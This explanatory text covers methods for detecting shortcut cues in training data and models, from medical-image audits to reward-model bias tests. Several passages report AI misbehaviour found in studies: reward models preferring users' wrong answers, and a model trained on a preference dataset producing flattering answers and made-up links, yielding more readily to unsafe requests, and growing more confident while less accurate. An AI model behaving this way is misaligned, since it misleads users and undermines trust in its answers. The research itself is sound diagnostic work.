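Word counts have no direct equivalent in a radiograph, where a single pixel means very little. But medical datasets often include records of the patient, the clinic and the equipment. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that uses these records to look for possible shortcuts.

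*Utility* is how much an attribute $A$ tells about the label $Y$. G-AUDIT measures it as mutual information,

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented radiographs, the two classes are almost equally common, so $H(Y)$ is about 1.00 bit. Knowing whether a film has a tag reduces the uncertainty to 0.31 bits, so the tag's utility is 0.69 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for the number of categories and for chance.

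*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. To measure it, G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the attribute, then computes the mutual information between the predicted and true values. It uses cross-validation, so each prediction comes from a network that did not train on that example.

A network can seem to detect an attribute that leaves no trace in the image. In *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) labeled some images of skin lesions as having an "invisible artifact". They applied the label more often to malignant lesions and left the images unchanged. Networks predicted the artifact well above chance because they could recognize malignant lesions. When the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the artifact's measured detectability was indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate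 networks for each class when the diagnosis affects how the image looks.

The result is a scatter plot of utility and detectability, with one point for each attribute. A model can use an attribute only if it can detect it in the input, and doing so helps it predict the label only if the two are related. The most likely shortcuts are therefore in the corner where utility and detectability are both high.

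Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
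| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height, image width and year have no medical link to cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced an image. Networks could still detect them after the researchers resized all images to the same dimensions.

The utilities look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a cue with such low utility could harm a model's performance. They added an artificial mark with a chosen utility to the training images, then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2 for marks with the utilities found in ISIC 2019. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was fully detectable and its relationship to the diagnosis reversed completely.

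They also audited 5,201 passages from medical records that experts had annotated for stigmatizing language about patients. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on the specialty could still perform differently by race or sex, because all obstetrics and gynecology patients in this dataset were female and about 95% of pediatric patients were Black.

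G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic's images often included a ruler, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The ISIC 2019 records used in the audit had no entry for rulers, so the plot has no point for them. Pavlak and colleagues had ruler records for another skin dataset, and found that the source of the image was more useful and more detectable than the ruler. An expert also has to judge the attributes that score high. For example, age is relevant to skin cancer, so Pavlak and colleagues left it out of their ranking of concerns.

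When the input consists of named fields, an audit doesn't need to assess detectability. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranks the fields of encrypted internet traffic by their mutual information with the label, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. An expert then inspects the top fields. The paper describes a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut, but it is necessary only for cues that predict the label on their own. In the two-sentence example, each code word has zero mutual information with the label, yet the two together reveal it.

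### Describing texts by their features

Records rarely cover tone, formatting or flattery. A *sparse autoencoder* can help describe such properties. It is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally) as a few active features out of many, in the hope that people can interpret each one. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run each document through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record how strongly each feature responds anywhere in the document. About 61,500 features have a short label, such as "mentions of dogs". The reader can be a different model from the one developers plan to train on the data.

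One use is to compare two datasets by how often each feature occurs in them. In tests on the outputs of different models, this approach found larger differences than methods that have a language model read and compare the texts. Those methods also cost two to eight times as much.

Another use, more relevant to spurious cues, is to find features that tend to occur together. There are about 1.9 billion possible pairs, and many correlations are uninteresting, such as "dog" with "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs that occur together much more often than by chance and whose labels have dissimilar meanings. As a test, they mixed 10 texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 ordinary texts. The method recovered the planted combinations. They also asked a language model to list correlations in the same texts, but it found the planted combinations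 in only some random orderings of the texts.

In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an openly available language model, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. This was because many answers to math problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the model that generated the data had been instructed to write.

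Tulu-3 had learned the habit. It tended to use the sentence for multi-part problems involving a character, and sometimes for programming questions. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used it. The sentence is harmless, but nobody had specified these triggers, and the language model used for comparison had not found the correlation.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset, in which each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. They first grouped features that tend to occur together, so that each group could stand for a broader behavior. They then sorted the examples by the topic of both responses, ignoring which one was chosen. For each topic, they measured how much more common a behavior was in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and subtracted the same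 difference for all other topics. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer in general, and longer texts activate more features.

Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it and compared the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes explained most of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which looks for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompts, predicted the changes less accurately ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much effect on the model.

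The analysis showed that some chosen responses in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model became less resistant to such requests. The version of the analysis for particular prompts also pointed to flattering answers about speculative physics and to links, almost always made up, in responses on sensitive topics. Both became more common after training. However, the model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) before training on the preference data, so Dolci was not the main source of that tendency.

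This is unusually direct evidence that people can anticipate a learned behavior from the data. However, the changes were measured with the same kind of features used to make the predictions, on prompts from the same dataset, so both would miss any behavior that the features don't capture. Jiang and colleagues note a similar limitation, which is that the available features depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder.

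### Finding wrong labels

Some training examples have a valid input but the wrong label. A common way to find them is to train a model on part of the data, predict the labels of the rest, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. People then review the examples where the prediction differs from the label.

A method called confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class, because models are more confident about some classes than others. The threshold is the average probability that the model assigns to the class on examples with that label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for pre-puberty and 0.7 for older children. If a film labeled pre-puberty gets a probability of 0.75 for the older class, the method flags it, because that probability is above the older class's threshold and the film's probability for pre-puberty is far below 0.9.

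Other methods track how a model's predictions change during training. The models in *Reason to Rote* answered mislabeled sums correctly before they learned the wrong answers, so a confident early prediction that contradicts the label can indicate a labeling error. The experiment by Attri and Guth suggests that disagreement between separately trained networks is another possible sign.

All of these methods treat a model's predictions as evidence about the labels, which is risky if the model uses a shortcut. Suppose the invented table of 1,000 radiographs came from such a check. The network gets 50 films wrong, and 46 of these are untagged pre-puberty films or tagged films of other ages. Their labels are correct. Deleting them as errors would remove 46 of the 60 films that contradict the tag, and a model trained on the remaining films would be even more likely to use the shortcut. The methods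 also tend to miss errors that follow a consistent rule. If one hospital mislabels every film in the same way, the model can learn that rule, and its predictions will then match the wrong labels.

### Tracing a prediction back to training examples

With a finished model, people can ask which training examples were responsible for a prediction. The direct way to find out is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every example would be far too expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) applied this older statistical technique to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. If $n$ is the number of training examples, removing example $i$ changes the loss on a test example by approximately

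$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_i.$$

The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to the model's parameters, and it describes how training on that example changes them. The vector $g_{\text{test}}$ is the same gradient for the test example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on example $i$ generally reduced the test loss. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move, so its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the data hardly constrain the model. A positive result means that removing the example would increase the test loss.

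A model with a single parameter shows how the estimate works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the model predicts the same age for every child, the loss is half the squared error, and the four training ages are 6, 7, 8 and 15. The best prediction is the mean, 9, so a test child aged 7 has a loss of 2. The gradient is $9-7=2$ for this child and $9-15=-6$ for the 15-year-old in the training data, and $H$ is 1. According to the formula, removing the 15-year-old changes the test loss by $\frac{1}{4}\times 2\times(-6) = -3$, which would make the loss negative. The mean actually moves to 7, and the loss falls by 2, to zero. The formula gives the right sign but the wrong size because it is accurate only for small changes, and this one removes a quarter of the training data.

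Large datasets avoid this problem, but neural networks bring others. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Training often stops earlier, and the loss is almost flat in many directions, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. Researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, and the choice of constant can affect the results. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that for neural networks the estimates often match retraining poorly, but are better at predicting what happens when the parameters stay close to their final values.

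For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ would also be far too large to store, with $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Newer estimators avoid storing the full $H$. TracIn (2020) leaves out $H$ and adds up the products of the two gradients at several points during training. TRAK (2023) compresses the gradients with random projections and averages over several models. EK-FAC approximates $H$ separately for each layer, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calculating a gradient for every text in a large training collection still takes a lot of compute, so researchers often preselect candidates and may miss relevant texts.

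For the bone-age network, one would rank the training films by their influence on a suspicious prediction and inspect the most influential ones. If those films all have a tag but show very different bones, the network may be relying on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested this approach with planted cues.

However, methods that estimate the effect of removing one example at a time can underestimate the influence of examples that share a common cue. If 440 films have the tag, removing one leaves 439 from which the network can learn the same rule, so each film may have very little influence even though together they determine the prediction. The network also fits tagged films easily, which makes their gradients small by the end of training. TracIn can partly avoid this by including early stages of training, when those gradients were larger. Adding up the influence of all tagged films gives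 an estimate for the whole group, but the approximation is least reliable for large changes such as removing so many films. Grouping the films this way also requires someone to have thought of the tag already.

### A cue in the data may go unused

When a partial-input baseline scores well, the data must contain a cue, but models that see the whole input may still not use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes. A high $z$ or a point in the worrying corner of the G-AUDIT plot also doesn't show that a trained model uses the cue. In the earlier audio experiments, models picked up only four of five correlations planted in the data. Influence functions do examine the trained model, but they return influential training examples rather than the properties the model relies on. If the most influential films share a tag, they may also share a scanner and a hospital, and the ranking cannot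 show which of these the network uses.

To find out whether a model relies on a suspected cue, one has to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applies this idea to natural language inference models, which might ignore the premise even when it is in their input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies it to language models that judge which step of an agent's run caused a failure. It moves one cue within the run and leaves the actual error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue.

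## Testing whether a model uses a suspected cue

The kind of experiment Pfungst ran on Hans also works on a trained model. The tester adds, removes or swaps the suspected cue, leaves the rest of the input unchanged, and compares the two outputs. If they differ, the model uses the cue, at least on that input. The tester doesn't need the training data or access to the model's internals.

### The spurious score

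For classifiers, the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, introduced earlier, turns this experiment into a single number. If the cue $c$ went with class $j$ in the training data, the score is

$$SC = \Pr\left[\,f(x \oplus c) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\,\right],$$

where $x$ is an input without the cue and $x \oplus c$ is the same input with the cue added. Suppose the bone-age network places 200 untagged films outside the pre-puberty class. Someone pastes the tag onto all 200, and the network moves 174 of them to pre-puberty. The spurious score is 174/200 = 0.87, just above the 0.85 threshold for reliance. The standard error is about 0.024, so another 200 films could easily give a score below that line.

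The score excludes films that the network already classifies as pre-puberty, because they cannot switch to that class. If 300 such films were included in a set of 500 tagged films, a network that did not use the tag would still classify 60% of the set as pre-puberty.

A high score can be misleading because any white letters in the corner might have had the same effect. Pasting in random letters of the same size controls for this. Removing the tag from tagged films can give a different result from adding it. A network that uses both the bones and the tag may keep its prediction when the tag is removed, but switch when a tag contradicts the bones. The score also misses changes in probability that don't switch the prediction. If the tag raised the probability of pre-puberty from 5% to 45% on every film, but another class remained more probable, the score would be zero.

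### Testing on images without the cue

Some cues, such as chest drains in X-rays, are hard to add or remove convincingly. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so a patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already. A model that uses drains as a cue will therefore do best on the patients who least need it. Instead of editing the images, one can test the model on patients without drains.

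Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Their test sets each had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share of pneumothorax images with a drain varied. They repeated the test on images from a second hospital. The table gives the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for skin lesions:

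| Pneumothorax images with a drain | Same source as training | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

In both places, the networks did worse on images without drains. This is weaker evidence than editing the images would give, because patients with drains may differ from the others in ways that also affect the image. Images with a drain but no pneumothorax would show most directly whether a drain alone can trigger the diagnosis, but the test sets had none.

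### Testing at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier, which learned to recognize hospitals, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from both places combined, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

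The pooled score was suspicious even without the Indiana results, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of its apparent skill came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any images, would score 0.861.

Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and a model can do worse at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as different labeling rules. So Zech and colleagues also varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899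 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, since the training sets were built to differ only in how well the hospital predicted the disease.

External testing can still miss cues that are common everywhere. Hospitals in general treat collapsed lungs with drains, and in the table above, the advantage from drains was larger at the second hospital (0.156) than at the first (0.080).

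### Varying how much a model encodes an attribute

Nobody can edit a patient's age out of an X-ray, and age is also a legitimate clue to many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead varied how much information about age a network kept. They gave a network that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs) a second output that predicted age. Training could then strengthen the age information in the shared part of the network, or remove some of it by reversing the gradient from the age output.

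They trained 125 versions this way and measured, for each, how accurately a simple predictor could recover age from the network's internal features and how much the true and false positive rates changed with the patient's age. If the network used age as a shortcut, those rates should vary less with age in versions with less age information.

In the original data, the correlation between the error in recovering age and the unevenness was weak but significant, at −0.22. It strengthened to −0.67 when Brown and colleagues selected training patients so that those with effusion were on average about 11 years older than those without. When they matched the ages, there was no significant correlation.

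They also tested a skin model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. The model encoded age strongly, and acne patients in its training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The correlation was −0.18 and not significant ($p = 0.07$), so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the lower sensitivity. The contrast with the X-ray data is weak, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 they took as evidence of a shortcut there.

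A firmer result is that encoding an attribute differs from using it. Among effusion models from which the predictor could recover age about equally well, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of life when the training data was age-matched and by 47% when it was biased. However, the method requires training many versions of a model, and the result describes the training setup more than any one finished model.

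### Length, formatting and agreement in reward models

Reward models are a good case for these tests because text is much easier to edit than an X-ray. The tests also matter because a language model trained on a reward model's scores will drift toward whatever raises them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that a sound reward model's score should not depend on properties that are irrelevant to quality. For instance, changing the length of a math solution should not change its score if the solution is no better or worse.

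Formatting allows an especially clean edit. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text, then strip out the markup without changing the words. The bias on a prompt $x$ is the difference between the two scores,

$$\Delta(x) = R(x, y_{\text{Markdown}}) - R(x, y_{\text{plain}}).$$

Sun and colleagues used the pairs to find ten internal features that responded to Markdown, then switched those features off. This raised the average accuracy of six reward models by 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can judge responses correctly despite differences in style.

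Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for length bias in *One Bias After Another* using grade-school math problems, where an answer can get longer and stay correct. For each problem they had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average), and a wordier version of the correct one (about 480 words). They counted how often each correct version scored higher than the wrong solution. A reward model unaffected by length would score the two correct versions above the wrong one equally often.

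Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy by having the user suggest an answer in a sentence added to the question. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion. Without this filter, a high score for the user's wrong answer would be ambiguous. The model might have scored that answer highest anyway, or it might be reasonable for the model to defer to the user when it can't identify the right answer. For the same reason, the spurious score counts only inputs where the cue could switch the model's output.

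The table shows how often each answer won:

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | User's wrong answer | User's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 89% |

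DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the familiar bias toward long answers. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and appeared to do so only when the correct answer was longer. The four newer models are biased toward short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

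All five models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The last column shows how often each model picked the correct answer when the user suggested it. This should be 100%, because each model had already picked the correct answer to these questions by itself. DeBERTa picked it only 60% of the time, so even a correct suggestion often upset its ranking, and its 63% partly reflects instability. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always picked the user's answer when it was correct, so its 58% looks much more like real deference.

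Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. For length, they subtracted the model's average internal activations over short answers from its average over long ones, which gave a direction for length, and then removed each new answer's component along that direction. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was long and hardly changed when it was short. The same method worked well for hedging. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction reduced the effect to below 4 points in every model. The method also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions of a list, but only in some models.

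This correction did not fix sycophancy. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, on the math questions, the preference for the user's wrong answers rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions that the model got wrong by itself, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. In other cases the correction did reduce harmful agreement, but it usually reduced helpful agreement too. Agreeing with a user is often right, and the model seems to represent good and bad agreement in much the same way. Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to correction, because style is mixed up with content.

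### Removing one bias can make another matter more

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for a correct answer, 1 point per hundred words and 1 point for confident wording. It compares two answers:

| Answer | Original score | Score without the length term |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged, 200 words | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, confident, 100 words | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The original model picks the correct answer, but partly for a bad reason. After its developers remove the length term, editing only the length no longer changes the score, so the model passes the length test. However, it now picks the wrong answer, because the preference for length no longer offsets the weight on confidence, which hasn't changed.

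Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this kind of shift in a real training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, against one of the Skywork reward models, with a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy and answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

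Runs without the length penalty showed neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy, so the penalty caused both. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalizing length discourages hedging, which reward models already score low, but shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably separate a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even when the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on the answers a language model will produce once trained on the corrected rewards, which may not resemble the test answers. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and shows that changing only the initial language model can produce all three outcomes.

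A fixed check can be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four stronger models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them length and score were more strongly correlated than before the correction.

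Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a bias-corrected reward model by using it to train at least two different language models, or to select their answers, and then measuring the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their correctness. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough to establish success by this standard. Even a full set of these measurements would not detect changes in properties that nobody chose to measure.

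### Where the tests fail

Editing tests are valid only if the edit changes nothing but the cue, and edits often change other things too. Blanking out a tag leaves a rectangle that no real X-ray has, and the network may react to the rectangle. A language model asked to change the tone of an answer may also correct its typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for a positive tone and 0.3 for clean spelling. A negative film review with typos scores 1.0, and its positive rewrite scores 1.8 because the rewriter also fixed the typos, so the effect of tone appears to be 0.8. Rewriting the positive version back to negative gives a review without typos that scores 1.3. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.5, which is the true effect of tone.

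Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of tone. The first condition is doubtful for a property like helpfulness. If a rewriter adds detail to make an answer more helpful and cuts detail to make it less so, the difference in length remains after both rewrites.

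Some cues cannot be edited in isolation. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognize which hospital an image came from, they divided each image into 49 regions and found that the network could identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average. Covering the metal token in the corner would have left most of that signal in place, and removing the rest would have meant hiding the lungs.

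The most serious limitation, which worst-group accuracy shares, is that a person or an AI agent that proposes edits has to suspect the cue first. Yang and colleagues criticize many corrections for reward models for similarly requiring developers to name the spurious property in advance. Lists of previously discovered cues help. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, mentions scanner models, chest drains, rulers and the markers that show left and right. But a list cannot include cues nobody has noticed yet. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colors, so air looked white. The researchers discovered this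 only afterwards, when looking through the images by hand.

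## Attribution maps of single predictions

People have to suspect a cue before they can edit it. An *attribution map* can show them which cues to suspect. It scores each part of an input by how much that part contributed to one output, and software can overlay an image's scores on it as colors. If the map highlights the hospital tag on a hand radiograph, even someone who has never thought about tags will notice it.

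### How to score the parts of an input

Let $f(x)$ be a network's score for one class, and let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$. The simplest map is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how quickly the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. It takes little computation, but changing a pixel slightly can affect the score very differently from removing it. Suppose the score rises with the tag's brightness $t$ up to 1 and then stays flat, so that $f = \min(t, 1)$. At $t = 2$ the gradient is zero and the tag appears dark on the map, although blanking it out would lower the score from 1 to 0.

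*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs from a neutral image $x'$, called the baseline, to the actual image $x$:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a black baseline, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient, 0.5, times the change in brightness, 2, gives the tag a score of 1, which is its full effect. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that matches the baseline always gets a score of zero. If the network treated an empty black corner as a sign of an older child, a map with a black baseline could not show it.

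LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the model near one input with a much simpler *surrogate* model. For an image, LIME divides the picture into segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model by minimizing

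$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if segment $k$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The weight $w_k$ is the segment's score. Suppose a radiograph has two segments, the tag and the wrist, and the network's probability of pre-puberty is 0.95 with both visible, 0.90 with only the tag, 0.15 with only the wrist and 0.10 with neither. The linear model fits these outputs exactly, with a weight of 0.80 for the tag and 0.05 for the wrist.

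*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts from the output and works backward through the network. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ (its activation times the connecting weight), the basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k.$$

If an output neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1, its output is 2, so it starts with a relevance of 2. The first input gets $\frac{3}{2}\times 2 = 3$ and the second gets $\frac{-1}{2}\times 2 = -1$. The two relevances add up to the output, and the negative one shows that the second input lowered the score for the class. Repeating the step down to the pixels keeps the total the same, except for what the network's constant terms absorb.

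The division can produce very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9 and the neuron has a relevance of 2, the inputs get 60 and −58. Adding a small constant to the denominator shrinks these numbers but loses some of the total relevance. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs get 30 and −29, which add up to 1 instead of 2.

These methods can disagree even about one neuron. Suppose the neuron with contributions 3 and −1 outputs zero whenever its total is negative, and both of its inputs equal 1. The gradient, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, and LRP all give 3 and −1. LIME gives 2.5 and −0.5 if it weights the four possible copies equally, because the second input lowers the output only when the first is present.

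### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could help people notice a bad classifier. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

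They then showed people ten of its predictions without explanations. Two were wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier. A little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using, though all of them also suggested other patterns. Trust dropped substantially after participants saw the LIME maps. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The two errors already pointed to snow, so the maps mainly helped people notice a pattern they could have seen without them.

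How LIME hides a segment can affect the result. *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that replacing a patch of snow with its average color produces an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The model's output may then hardly change, so the snow gets too low a score. Black patches give different maps, but they also add shapes that no photograph has. *LIMEtree* takes this sensitivity as a reason to doubt the original explanation. However, the classifier's predictions on the 60 further photographs also followed the background, which is separate evidence that it used snow.

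Text is easier because one can delete words. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes a well-known example in which a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 92.4% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that much of this accuracy came from a quirk of the dataset that would not help with other documents.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

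Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

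The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from one region, showed a similar drop when tested on images from the first sources. Using simpler models did not reduce the drop, and neither did counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. The radiologist result makes it less likely that the drop came from different labeling standards in the two datasets.

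To see which cues were responsible, DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here COVID-negative images from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, image edges and the shoulder region.

DeGrave and colleagues used these maps to decide what to test. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with the effects of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers lowered the network's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and raised them about a millionfold for the negative one. No random swap lowered the positive image's odds by more, and only four raised the negative image's odds by more. Moving the shoulders of a negative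 image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds sharply. These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps, although each result comes from very few images.

### Background noise in diffraction patterns

In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a study in *Communications Materials* of two neural networks that estimate how much of each of two crystal structures, alpha and beta, is present in the titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V. The networks base their estimates on Bragg reflections, the peaks that form when X-rays scatter from a crystal. The positions of these peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged.

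Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a comparison of two networks. The researchers pretrained the first on the everyday photographs of ImageNet and gave the second an additional round of training on simulated diffraction patterns. They then fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns, and both were highly accurate in conventional tests. But robustness tests and attention maps, which show the parts of an input that a network weights most heavily, revealed that the first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, and the second on the Bragg reflections.

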